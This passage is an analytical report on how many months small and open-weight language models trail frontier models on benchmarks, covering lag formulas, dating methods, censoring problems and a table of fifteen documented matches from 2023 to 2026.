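Whether weaker models eventually catch up can also depend on the measure. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that they do, because extra computing brings diminishing returns. A year later, the same researchers and two colleagues qualified this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), where they showed that the gap closes on some measures and persists or widens on others.

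Their "meek" models are not necessarily small. They are models whose developer spends the same amount on training every year, while the frontier developer spends more and more. Both benefit from better chips and better training methods. The paper combines all of this into effective compute, C, which grows from the same starting point C₀ for both:

fixed budget: C = C₀ × aᵗ

frontier: C = C₀ × bᵗ, with b > a > 1

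Here t is time in years. As an illustration, the researchers assume that chips improve 1.36-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, so a is about 3.8. Frontier spending also triples every year, which makes b about 11.4.

Let P(C) be the performance that effective compute C produces on some measure. The gap between the two models is then P(C₀bᵗ) − P(C₀aᵗ). If the measure has an upper limit, as a test scored from 0% to 100% does, the gap shrinks to zero as t grows, because both models approach the same limit.

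If the measure has no upper limit, the gap shrinks to zero only when P grows more slowly than log log C, an extremely slow rate. (The proof also needs a technical condition that rules out erratic growth.) Three cases show what happens at that rate and above it:

| Performance grows like | Gap between frontier and fixed budget |
|---|---|
| log log C | Approaches a constant, log(log b / log a) |
| log C | Widens by the same amount every year, log b − log a |
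| A positive power of C | Widens exponentially |

Weaker models fall ever further behind on the important unbounded measures, though not on all unbounded measures. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that the capability scale of Ho and colleagues rises roughly with log C. If that continues, a developer with a fixed budget will fall steadily further behind on the ECI.

The same ability can be bounded or unbounded depending on how people express it. One of the paper's examples is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that it completes half the time. It has no upper limit, but the success rate on one-hour tasks cannot exceed 100%. The researchers publish the code for their illustration, which assumes that the frontier time horizon doubles every seven months. Running their formulas for four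 dates gives these figures:

| Date | Time horizon: frontier / fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks: frontier / fixed budget | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.1 hours / 22 minutes | 51% / 29% | 11 months |
| March 2027 | 11 hours / 1.3 hours | 89% / 56% | 22 months |
| March 2031 | 1,325 hours / 18 hours | 99.8% / 92% | 43 months |
| March 2035 | 154,000 hours / 248 hours | almost 100% / 99% | 65 months |

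The researchers call these curves stylised and do not offer them as forecasts. In the curves, the gap in time horizon widens enormously, while the gap in success rate grows from 22 to 33 percentage points and then almost disappears. A user who needs help only with one-hour tasks would eventually notice little difference between the models, but one who wants to hand over whole projects would notice a larger difference every year.

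The last column is not in the paper but follows from the same formulas. At time t, the fixed-budget model has the effective compute that the frontier had at time ρt, where ρ = log a / log b, or about 0.55. The lag is therefore (1 − ρ)t, which grows by 5.4 months every year. This holds for any measure that keeps rising with compute, whether or not it has an upper limit. If it does, the score gap can shrink towards zero while the lag keeps growing, so a narrowing gap on a benchmark is not evidence that the lag is constant or falling.

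### How much depends on the budgets

Frontier developers may not be able to triple their spending every year for long. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the sorting of measures stays the same if effective compute grows as a power of time, such as t² against t³, instead of exponentially. The gap on bounded tests still closes, but later. They warn that growth slower than this could change the result, especially for unbounded measures.

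The lag is much more sensitive to budgets. Suppose the frontier developer has ten times as much effective compute as its rival, and both amounts grow at the same constant rate. The lag in years is then constant, at log 10 divided by the log of the yearly growth factor. That is about 21 months if effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year, and about 11 months if it grows 11.4-fold. The gap in time horizon, measured in hours, would still keep widening. The lag stays constant only if the weaker developer's effective compute grows as fast as the frontier's.

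Scores on bounded tests also do not converge if the weaker developer stops improving. Frontier companies may keep their best methods and data secret, which would slow everyone else. The researchers reply that the gap still closes eventually, as long as some progress reaches the whole field.

Small models face another obstacle because the limit is on their parameters rather than on money. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper models a language model's prediction error as the sum of a fixed minimum, a term that shrinks with more parameters and a term that shrinks with more training text. If a model is capped at 4.5 billion parameters, more text can reduce only the last term. Unless better methods also reduce the error due to size, small models could level off below frontier models and never close the gap, even on a bounded test.

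Unlike the fixed-budget developer, developers of small models can spend more on training every year, and through distillation they also benefit from other companies' spending on larger models. Small models could therefore catch up faster than the fixed-budget calculation implies, at least until they reach the limit of what their parameters can hold.

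## Dating when a small model caught up

Suppose a small model comes out on date t and scores s on some benchmark. Its lag is:

lag = t − F(s)

As before, F(s) is the first date on which any frontier model scored at least s. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies the same rule to open-weight models of any size. For example, DeepSeek-R1 had a lag of 130 days because it came out that long after a closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index.

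The rule gives the lag of one model. To get the lag of a class of models, t must be the release date of the first model in the class to reach s. In Epoch AI's gaming-card data, for example, three models scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The first was a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and the last was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, released that August. A frontier model had reached 62% in September 2024. The rule gives 4.3 months for the first model and 10.7 for the last, so the lag of gaming-card models at 62% is 4.3 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* avoids measuring the lag from later models by counting only open-weight models that beat every earlier one, which leaves 23 of the 324 it tracks.

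Both the frontier model and the small model should be dated from the day the public could first use them. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so counting from the announcement would add almost four months to the lag. Companies also use models internally before releasing them. For example, Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

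The best open model's lag also grows every day until another open model beats it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters became public on November 4, 2026. By December 3, Raschka put it 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the average over release days, and anyone giving an estimate should say which average it is.

### When no frontier model has the same score

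Companies release frontier models weeks or months apart, and a small model rarely gets exactly the same score as one of them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes three ways to deal with this, two of which count from the release of a frontier model. One uses the next frontier model above the small model's score, as the formula does. This tends to underestimate the lag, because frontier developers probably passed that score some time before that model's release. The other uses the last frontier model that the small model beat, which tends to overestimate the lag.

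The choice of which frontier model to count from can change the estimated lag a lot. EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, LG's 7.8-billion-parameter model, scored 62.6% on GPQA Diamond in March 2025. The nearest frontier models in Epoch's table are o1-mini, with 62% in September 2024, and o1, with 75% in December 2024. The lag is 3.4 months counting from o1 and 6.2 months counting from o1-mini. If EXAONE had scored 0.6 points lower, the formula would have given 6.2 months.

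Epoch's table also leaves out o1-preview, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-mini. If o1-preview scored at least 62.6%, the correct lag is 6.2 months rather than 3.4. In general, the measured lag is too short when a frontier model is missing from the data and too long when a small model is.

The third way is to fit a line to each series and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. If frontier scores follow a + b × date and small models' scores follow c + d × date, the lag at score s is:

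lag = (s − c) / d − (s − a) / b

If both lines have the same slope, the lag is the same at every score s. If small models improve faster, the lag shrinks as s rises, and if they improve more slowly, it grows.

scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they use all the data and show whether the lag is changing, but concedes that they hide sudden breaks in a trend. The three methods gave different results for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that came out in July 2026. On the ECI, it was 4.4 months behind the next US model above it and 5.3 months behind the one below, while the fitted lines were 6.1 months apart. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the corresponding figures were 1.2, 1.6 and 2.9 months. The fitted lines describe how far Chinese models usually trail, so a release that is unusually good for its date will beat them.

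The formula is best for dating a single match because anyone can check it, provided the estimate also gives the date of the frontier model just below. Fitted lines are better for describing a long series.

Researchers also have to decide whether a near miss counts as catching up. In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI re-estimated the ECI many times from resampled benchmark scores. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of those runs. By this rule, open models were four months behind on average. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch also allowed statistical ties in an October 2025 study, so it counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126.

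### One release, many lags

A model that scores far above its predecessors reaches many scores on the same day, and each has its own lag. For example, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4, while Raschka puts it 71 days behind. These can both be right, because the 16 months is the lag at GPT-4's score and the 71 days is the lag at Llama's own, higher score.

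A small model that sets a new record is the first small model to reach every score between the old record and its own. The frontier reached the lower of these scores earlier, so the lag is shortest at the model's own score. An analyst who records only that lag for each model therefore gets a lower average than one who records the lag at every score the model was first to reach.

*How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds 5 percentage points apart on most of its 17 benchmarks. For each threshold, it measures the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. If the same pair of models crosses several thresholds on one benchmark, the lag is counted once. The analysis also drops a threshold if nobody tested a major model that would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the analysts overruled it in some cases, only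 to keep thresholds it had rejected.

One remaining bias is that the first model to cross a threshold often scored a little higher by luck, and testing more models gives more chances for this to happen. Most benchmarks test more closed models than open ones, so the starting dates may be slightly too early and the lags slightly too long.

### Epoch AI's gaming-card study

The often-quoted lag of 6 to 12 months comes from Epoch AI's August 2025 study of open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card. Epoch AI calculated the largest model that would fit by adding the memory needed for parameters at about 4 bits each, a KV cache of 8,000 tokens and other software. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, so some of the progress in the study may come from the higher limit. A phone-sized limit of 4.5 billion parameters would not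 have risen in the same way.

The limit also allows too little memory for the long answers that reasoning models produce. Epoch notes that answers of 20,000 tokens would more than double the cache. By Epoch's arithmetic, that would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on the newer card. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which had the highest GPQA Diamond score of the open models in the study, would no longer fit.

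Epoch compared these open models with closed frontier models from GPT-4 in June 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. It took most of the open models' scores from Artificial Analysis. When it had no independent score, it used the developers' own figures, which tend to be slightly higher. It then fitted a straight line to the record-setting models in each group and averaged the distance between the lines.

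| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena rating | Which of two anonymous answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The first three lags are similar but not independent, because the version of the index that Epoch used included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The upper end of "6 to 12 months" is based entirely on the chat ratings.

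The lag is longer on the chat ratings, which come from prompts that users write themselves. This fits Epoch's warning that benchmark tuning may hide a longer lag in real use, but it is weak evidence because Epoch notes that the ratings also have limitations.

An average lag such as 12.4 months also can't show whether the lag is constant, even when the underlying data could. Open models that run on a gaming card gained 125 rating points a year, while frontier models gained 80. At those rates, the lag shrinks by 5.4 months for every 100-point rise in rating. If the trends held, the lag would be well above 12.4 months at low ratings and well below it at high ratings.

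### Two worked examples

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, on May 28, 2025. It has 8.2 billion parameters, so it is too large to count as small here, but Epoch's table has three scores for it.

| Measure | Score | First frontier model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 61 | o1-mini (62), September 2024 | 8.5 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 74 | GPT-4o (74), May 2024 | 12.5 months |
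| Intelligence Index | 42 | o1-mini (43), September 2024 | 8.5 months |

The MMLU-Pro lag is four months longer than the other two, largely because frontier scores on that test barely rose in mid-2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75 in June, and an updated version scored 77 in October. DeepSeek's model scored 74. Its lag would have been 11.2 months with a score of 75 and 7.2 months with a score of 76, which is more than five months shorter than its actual lag. Any lag is therefore worth recalculating with the small model's score a point or two higher and lower.

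Hunyuan-4B, the only small model in the study, has 4.2 billion parameters. In Epoch's table, it scores 61.1 on GPQA Diamond and 51.91 on MMLU-Pro. This combination is odd because the model equals DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond but trails it by 22 points on MMLU-Pro.

The two scores come from different versions of Hunyuan-4B, according to the model card, the developer's description of the model (Tencent, 2025). The 61.1 belongs to the "Instruct" version, which has had further training to follow instructions and, by default, reasons before it answers, while the 51.91 belongs to the "Pretrain" version, which has only learned to continue text. Epoch's entry for the larger Hunyuan-7B mixes its two versions in the same way.

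Only the model's GPQA Diamond score of 61.1 is usable. o1-mini had passed that score in September 2024, and Tencent released the model on July 30, 2025, so the lag is 10.5 months. The MMLU-Pro score of 52 would have given a lag of 17 months, counted from Claude 3 Opus. That would have been too short if GPT-4 Turbo, which has no MMLU-Pro score in the table, had already passed 52 in November 2023.

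A phone would run a compressed version of the model. The Instruct version scored 58.1 on GPQA Diamond after Tencent quantised it to 4 bits. The lag is still 10.5 months, because no frontier model in the table scored between 54 and 60 before o1-mini. The formula can miss a real loss of ability when the frontier has just made a large jump.

These are Tencent's own figures, and a full check would need an independent test.

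### Lags with a missing date

Sometimes the data do not go back far enough to show when a frontier model first reached a small model's score, so they give only a minimum lag. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, had an LM Arena rating of 1,215 when Epoch compiled its data. The earliest frontier model in the table, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, had 1,275, so Llama's lag is at least 13 months. If the original GPT-4 of March 2023 was already at 1,215 or above, the lag is at least 16 months.

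This problem affects 12 of the 22 open models with chat ratings in the table, all of which rate below that version of GPT-4. Leaving them out would remove the oldest and weakest models. Treating each minimum as the exact lag would make the average too low.

More often, the second date is missing because no small model has reached the score yet. In the earlier invented example, small models reached 50%, 60% and 70% after lags of 12, 18 and 24 months. Suppose the frontier also reached 80% in January 2025 and no small model had done so by December 2026. The three completed lags average 18 months, but the lag at 80% is already 23 months, so the average over all four scores must be at least 19.25 months. Leaving out the unfinished lag makes small models look closer to the frontier than they are.

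The median is less affected by an unfinished case. The median of the four lags will lie between 20.5 and 21 months, whatever the lag at 80% turns out to be. With more data, researchers can use survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers developed for trials in which some patients are still alive at the end. These methods can account for a lag having lasted at least 23 months without assuming when it will end.

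Unfinished cases can also create a false trend. If frontier models first reached a score in December 2025, any lag completed by December 2026 must be 12 months or less. Scores from 2023 have had time for much longer lags. A chart that plots completed lags by the frontier model's release date will therefore tend to slope downwards at the end, even if the actual lag has not changed.

*How far behind are open models?* avoids this by dating each lag to when the open model caught up. A lag that ended in December 2026 can be of any length, so recent lags are comparable with old ones. But this method records nothing when no model catches up. If small models stopped improving tomorrow, no new lags would appear and the latest average would not change. A list of lags should therefore also include the scores that small models have not yet reached and how long ago frontier models reached each one.

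### Splitting the lag in two

The lag of small models is the sum of two shorter ones. Let O(s) be the date on which the first open-weight model of any size reached score s, and S(s) the date on which the first small model did:

S(s) − F(s) = [O(s) − F(s)] + [S(s) − O(s)]

The first bracket is the time until an open-weight model of any size reaches a given ability. The second is the additional time until a small model reaches it.

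Frontier models passed 61% on GPQA Diamond on September 12, 2024. A reasonable date for the first open-weight model to do so is January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, since a smaller model distilled from R1 scored 62% in Epoch's table. That was 130 days after the frontier models, and Hunyuan-4B followed 191 days later, on July 30. More than half of the 321-day lag therefore came after a large open-weight model had already caught up.

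Most of the recent estimates cover only the first wait.

| Open-weight models studied | Measure | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on each day, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 without ties | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |
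| Amazon Ergo, on December 3, 2026 | Progress Index | 177 days | Raschka |

The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a four-month-old closed model on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but only as well as a seven-month-old one on longer exercises. Ergo is the best American open-weight model on the Progress Index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best from any country.

These estimates put large open-weight models roughly three to seven months behind, but they don't establish whether that lag is shrinking. In the partly jokingly titled *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on that date. But when Dborin repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure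 for the best open-weight model on that date was 93 days, although on a different index. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag has grown since January 2025 and is longer on private tests than on public ones.

These figures measure the lag of open models, not small ones. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are more than 600 times the limit for a small model, and no phone or laptop could hold them. The wait for an open model depends largely on how much its developers spend, how quickly they learn the frontier companies' methods and whether they publish their best work. The wait for a small model depends on how much ability developers can fit into a few billion parameters. If a company published a frontier model's parameters tomorrow, the wait for an open model with that score would drop to zero, but phones would be no closer to running anything as capable.

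## The record of matches, 2022 to 2026

Small models have often matched earlier frontier models, but few of these matches have a score and a date for both models. The table lists fifteen that do. Each lag is the time between the release of the first frontier model known to have scored at least as high as the small model and the release of the small model itself. The frontier scores go back to November 2022, and the earliest small model in the table came out in December 2023.

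| Small model | Parameters | Released | Test | Score | First frontier model at that score | Lag in months | Who ran the small model's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | Dec 2023 | MMLU | 56.3 | GPT-3.5, Nov 2022 | 12.4 | Microsoft |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | Apr 2024 | MMLU | 68.8 | GPT-3.5, Nov 2022 | 16.8 | Microsoft |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | Apr 2024 | BIG-Bench Hard | 71.7 | GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 13.3 | Microsoft |
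| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | Apr 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 40.1 | GPT-4 Turbo, Nov 2023 | 17.7 | Alibaba or a third party |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | Apr 2025 | AIME 2025 | 36.8 | o1, Dec 2024 | 4.8 | Alibaba or a third party |
| Hunyuan-4B | 4.2 billion | Jul 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 61.1 | o1-mini, Sep 2024 | 10.5 | Tencent |
| Hunyuan-4B | 4.2 billion | Jul 2025 | AIME 2025 | 66.5 | o1, Dec 2024 | 7.8 | Tencent |
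| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4 billion | Aug 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 65.8 | o1, Dec 2024 | 8.0 | Alibaba or a third party |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 4 billion | Aug 2025 | AIME 2025 | 81.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | 4.4 | Alibaba or a third party |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Nov 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 46.7 | Claude 3 Opus, Feb 2024 | 20.3 | Weibo |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Nov 2025 | AIME 2025 | 74.4 | o1, Dec 2024 | 11.1 | Weibo |
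| VibeThinker-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Nov 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | 9.6 | Weibo |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | Jun 2026 | GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | o1, Dec 2024 | 18.3 | Weibo |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | Jun 2026 | AIME 2025 | 91.4 | Grok 4, Jul 2025 | 11.2 | Weibo |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | Jun 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | gpt-oss-120b, Aug 2025 | 10.3 | Weibo |

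BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and AIME 2025 is a 30-question competition exam for American school students. All five reasoning models in the table were tested on both AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, which makes their lags easier to compare.

Most of the scores from 2025 and 2026 come from two papers by researchers at Weibo, the Chinese social media company. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced VibeThinker-1.5B, and *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced its successor. Each team tested its own model and collected published scores for the others. The frontier scores on GPQA Diamond come from Epoch AI, and o1's 79.2% on AIME 2025 comes from *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a paper on a 32-billion-parameter model.

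None of these sources has scores for o1-preview, which OpenAI released 84 days before o1. If o1-preview had reached the scores the table lists for o1, five of the lags would be 2.8 months longer.

### GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4

Phi-3-mini was roughly level with GPT-3.5. In *Phi-3 Technical Report*, it scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (8.38 to 8.35 out of 10), on BIG-Bench Hard (71.7 to 68.3) and on a test of common sense (80.2 to 79.6). It scored lower on MMLU and on a set of medical exam questions (53.8 to 63.4), and its average over all the tests was 69.7, against 72.8 for GPT-3.5.

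Microsoft compared Phi-3-mini with the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. That version wasn't a frontier model, because GPT-4 had been out since March, so the 5.6 months between it and Phi-3-mini don't measure the lag behind the frontier. The table assumes that the original GPT-3.5 could already score 68.8% on MMLU. It also assumes GPT-4 was the first model to score 71.7 on BIG-Bench Hard, since even the later GPT-3.5 fell short of that.

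Matches for Phi-3-mini's successor are harder to date. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) compares the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini with other open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters and finds it about as good as models twice its size, which is little evidence of how it compares with frontier models. Phi-4-mini also did worse on one programming test than the model it replaced, scoring 65.3 to Phi-3.5-mini's 70.0.

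The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.1% in April 2025, so small models passed the original GPT-4 on this test at most 25.5 months after its release. Another small model may have passed it earlier. The larger Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, had reached 33% a year before Qwen3-1.7B.

### GPT-4o and Gemma 4 E4B

Tunguz wrote in April 2026 that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, running entirely on a phone, matched GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o came out. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 and Google released Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026, so the interval is right, but whether E4B matched GPT-4o depends on the test.

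The post's chart uses HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and a footnote adds MATH, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Google DeepMind's model card reports a result for only one of these four tests, GPQA Diamond, on which E4B scored 58.6%, well above the 49% that Epoch lists for GPT-4o. Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E4B (Reasoning)* (2026) gives a similar score of 57.6% from independent testing by Artificial Analysis.

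On MMLU-Pro, however, E4B is still behind. It scored 69.4%, against 74% for GPT-4o. It even fell just short of Claude 3 Opus, which scored 70% and was 25 months old by then. (The launch page from Google DeepMind lists the same 69.4% under MMMLU, a multilingual test on which the model card gives 76.6%, so one of the two labels must be wrong.)

E4B did better on programming. Its 52.0% on LiveCodeBench v6 is higher than the 44.7% that Xu and colleagues list for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released almost a year after GPT-4o. But v6 has two versions, with 131 and 454 problems, and scores tend to be higher on the longer one. Google doesn't specify which it used.

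The published results also don't show whether people would like E4B's answers as much as GPT-4o's. Google's launch page gives LM Arena ratings for the two largest Gemma 4 models but not for E4B. Artificial Analysis gave E4B a rating of 178 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work with a human baseline of 1,000. MiniCPM5-2B, which has a third as many parameters, got 831.

The post also overstates how much smaller E4B is. Tunguz compares 1.8 trillion parameters with 4 billion and gets a 450-fold reduction. E4B has 8 billion parameters in total, which makes the reduction 225-fold. The 1.8 trillion is also doubtful, because it is Epoch's figure for the June 2023 GPT-4, and Epoch has no figure for GPT-4o.

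With 8 billion parameters, E4B is too large to count as a small model, and a smaller model had already matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the only one of Tunguz's four tests that Google reports. Hunyuan-4B, with about half as many parameters as E4B, scored 61.1% on that test in July 2025, so small models lagged GPT-4o's release by less than 15 months there, rather than 23.

E4B is still a large improvement on its predecessor, Gemma 3n E4B. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026), it scored 19 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, compared with 6 for its predecessor.

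### The first reasoning models

Small models caught up with the first reasoning models faster than they had with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Hunyuan-4B reached o1-mini's level on GPQA Diamond in 10.5 months. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 passed o1's score on AIME 2025 eight months after o1's release.

One reason is that the last stage of training, which teaches a model to reason at length, is cheap for a small model. Weibo started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had already trained mostly on mathematical text, and which scored 4.3% on AIME 2025. Weibo first trained it on many different worked solutions to each kind of problem, then on problems with checkable answers. The second step gave the most weight to problems the model solved about half the time, because it had the most to learn from them. The resulting model, VibeThinker-1.5B, scored 74.4%. This stage cost about $7,800, not counting what Alibaba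 had spent on the original model.

Weibo's VibeThinker-3B reached some frontier scores very quickly. It scored 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad-level problems, for a lag of 6.9 months behind Gemini 3 Pro. Weibo used stronger models to write the worked solutions for VibeThinker-3B, so the lag partly depended on when those models became available.

The researchers also ran it on eight LeetCode programming contests from April and May 2026. It solved the problem on the first submission in 123 of 128 attempts, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 124 for Gemini 3 Flash. Both of those models came out in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. Short contest problems are a poor guide to overall ability, though, since Claude Opus 4.6, a newer and generally stronger model than either, solved only 111.

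The table leaves out the scores that VibeThinker-3B achieved with Claim-Level Reliability Assessment (CLR), because CLR needs 32 attempts at every problem. The model picks out five key claims in each attempt and tries to disprove them. An attempt then counts towards its answer with this weight:

weight = (share of claims that survive)⁵

CLR gives an attempt with one failed claim out of five a weight of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. It raised the AIME 2025 score from 91.4% to 96.7%. The first model in Weibo's comparison to score that high was GLM-5 in February 2026, so counting the CLR score would reduce the lag from 11.2 months to 4.1. On GPQA Diamond, CLR added only 2.7 points, which would not change the lag.

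### A short lag and a long one

The shortest lag in the table is 4.4 months, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on AIME 2025. The model scored 81.3%, and the first frontier model to reach that score was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 86.7% in March 2025. The earlier o1 had scored 79.2%, which is lower by less than one question on a 30-question exam. If the small model had scored 79%, its lag would have been measured from o1 and would have been 8.0 months.

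The longest lag is 20.3 months, for VibeThinker-1.5B on GPQA Diamond. It scored 46.7%, just below Claude 3 Opus's 47%. If it had scored half a point higher, it would have been compared with GPT-4o, and the lag would have been 17.8 months.

These near misses explain part of the difference, but more of it comes from how frontier models improved on each test. On GPQA Diamond, their scores rose gradually, from 31% in June 2023 to 42% in November 2023, 47% in February 2024 and 54% in June 2024. A small model with a modest score can therefore match quite an old frontier model.

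High scores on AIME, by contrast, arrived suddenly with reasoning models, which partly explains the short lag on that test. Even in April 2025, GPT-4.1, which answers without reasoning first, scored only 37.0% on AIME 2025. Probably no model before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, could have scored 70% or 80%. A small model that reached such a score in August 2025 was therefore at most about 11 months behind, however slowly small models were improving.

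The measured lag depends on the test. VibeThinker-1.5B has a lag of 11.1 months on AIME 2025 and 20.3 months on GPQA Diamond. All five reasoning models have a longer lag on GPQA Diamond, by 3 to 13 months.

VibeThinker-1.5B is also a specialist, so its long lag isn't representative of small models in general. Weibo trained it for maths and programming, starting from a model trained mostly on maths. Hunyuan-4B had scored 14 points higher on GPQA Diamond three months earlier. The lag of VibeThinker-3B, which started from a programming model, is unrepresentative too. Its score of 70.2% came 18.3 months after o1, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 had come within five points of that score ten months earlier.

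Qwen3.5-4B did better still, scoring 76.2% on GPQA Diamond. It came out in early 2026, about 13 months after the first frontier model to reach that score. At roughly 4.6 billion parameters, it is slightly over the size limit. That estimate follows from Artificial Analysis's report that MiniCPM5-2B, with 2.6 billion parameters, is 44% smaller.

### The newest small models

Artificial Analysis published results for its Progress Index on December 9, 2026. The best small model was Nanbeige4.3-3B, with a score of 281. K2 Horizon 3.7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, was second with 239, and Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B was third with 229.

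K2 Horizon 3.7B probably came out between September and November. On September 7, Artificial Analysis named MiniCPM5-2B and Granite 4.2 3B as the two best models under 4 billion parameters and didn't mention K2 Horizon. By November, K2 Horizon led Artificial Analysis's ranking of models with up to 4 billion parameters.

| Small model | Progress Index, November 2026 | Progress Index, December 2026 |
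|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-3B | Not yet listed | 281 |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | 242 | 239 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 216 | 229 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 221 | Below 229 |
| Nanbeige4.1-3B | 180 | Below 229 |

LFM3-1.7B gained 13 points between the two rankings and K2 Horizon lost 3. The index is a statistical estimate, so a model's score can change when the firm adds new results. But Nanbeige4.3-3B's lead of 42 points is much larger than these changes.

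The Nanbeige series has improved quickly. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a first version that beat the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B on AIME and on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions. *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) followed in February and beat Qwen3-32B on most tests, ten months after that model's release. It improved most on long searches with tools, where its largest gain was from 19.4 to 69.9. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes the next version, which came out in July. These comparisons are mainly with other open-weight models, so they show small models overtaking medium-sized ones but don't measure the lag behind the frontier.

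The Progress Index should make it possible to measure that lag, but Artificial Analysis doesn't name the frontier models that first reached 239 and 281. The firm's AI Trends page charts the index over time but doesn't list scores for older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index has scores for the old frontier models but none for recent small ones.

We can still use Epoch AI's dates and scores for frontier models to work out what each score on its index would mean for Nanbeige4.3-3B.

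| If Nanbeige4.3-3B scored | First frontier model at that score | Its lag would be |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 29.6 months |
| 141 | o1, December 2024 | 24.1 months |
| 147 | o3, April 2025 | 19.8 months |
| 150 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 16.1 months |
| 153 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 12.7 months |

The date for 141 is an inference. Epoch reports that o1 led the index for a little over three months. During that time o3-mini came out and scored 141.4, so o1 must have scored higher.

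For the popular rule of a one-to-two-year lag to hold, Nanbeige4.3-3B would need to score between about 141 and 153 on Epoch's index. That range runs from the level of GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, to above GPT-5 itself. A model with 4.17 billion parameters seems unlikely to reach the top of it. Testing the model on a few of the index's benchmarks would show whether it falls within the range.

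### Medians and scatter

The median of the fifteen lags is 11.1 months. Only six fall between 12 and 24 months, and the other nine are shorter.

| Group | Matches | Median lag in months | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| 2024 | 2 | 15.0 | 13.3 to 16.8 |
| 2025 | 9 | 9.6 | 4.4 to 20.3 |
| 2026 | 3 | 11.2 | 10.3 to 18.3 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 5 | 7.8 | 4.4 to 11.2 |
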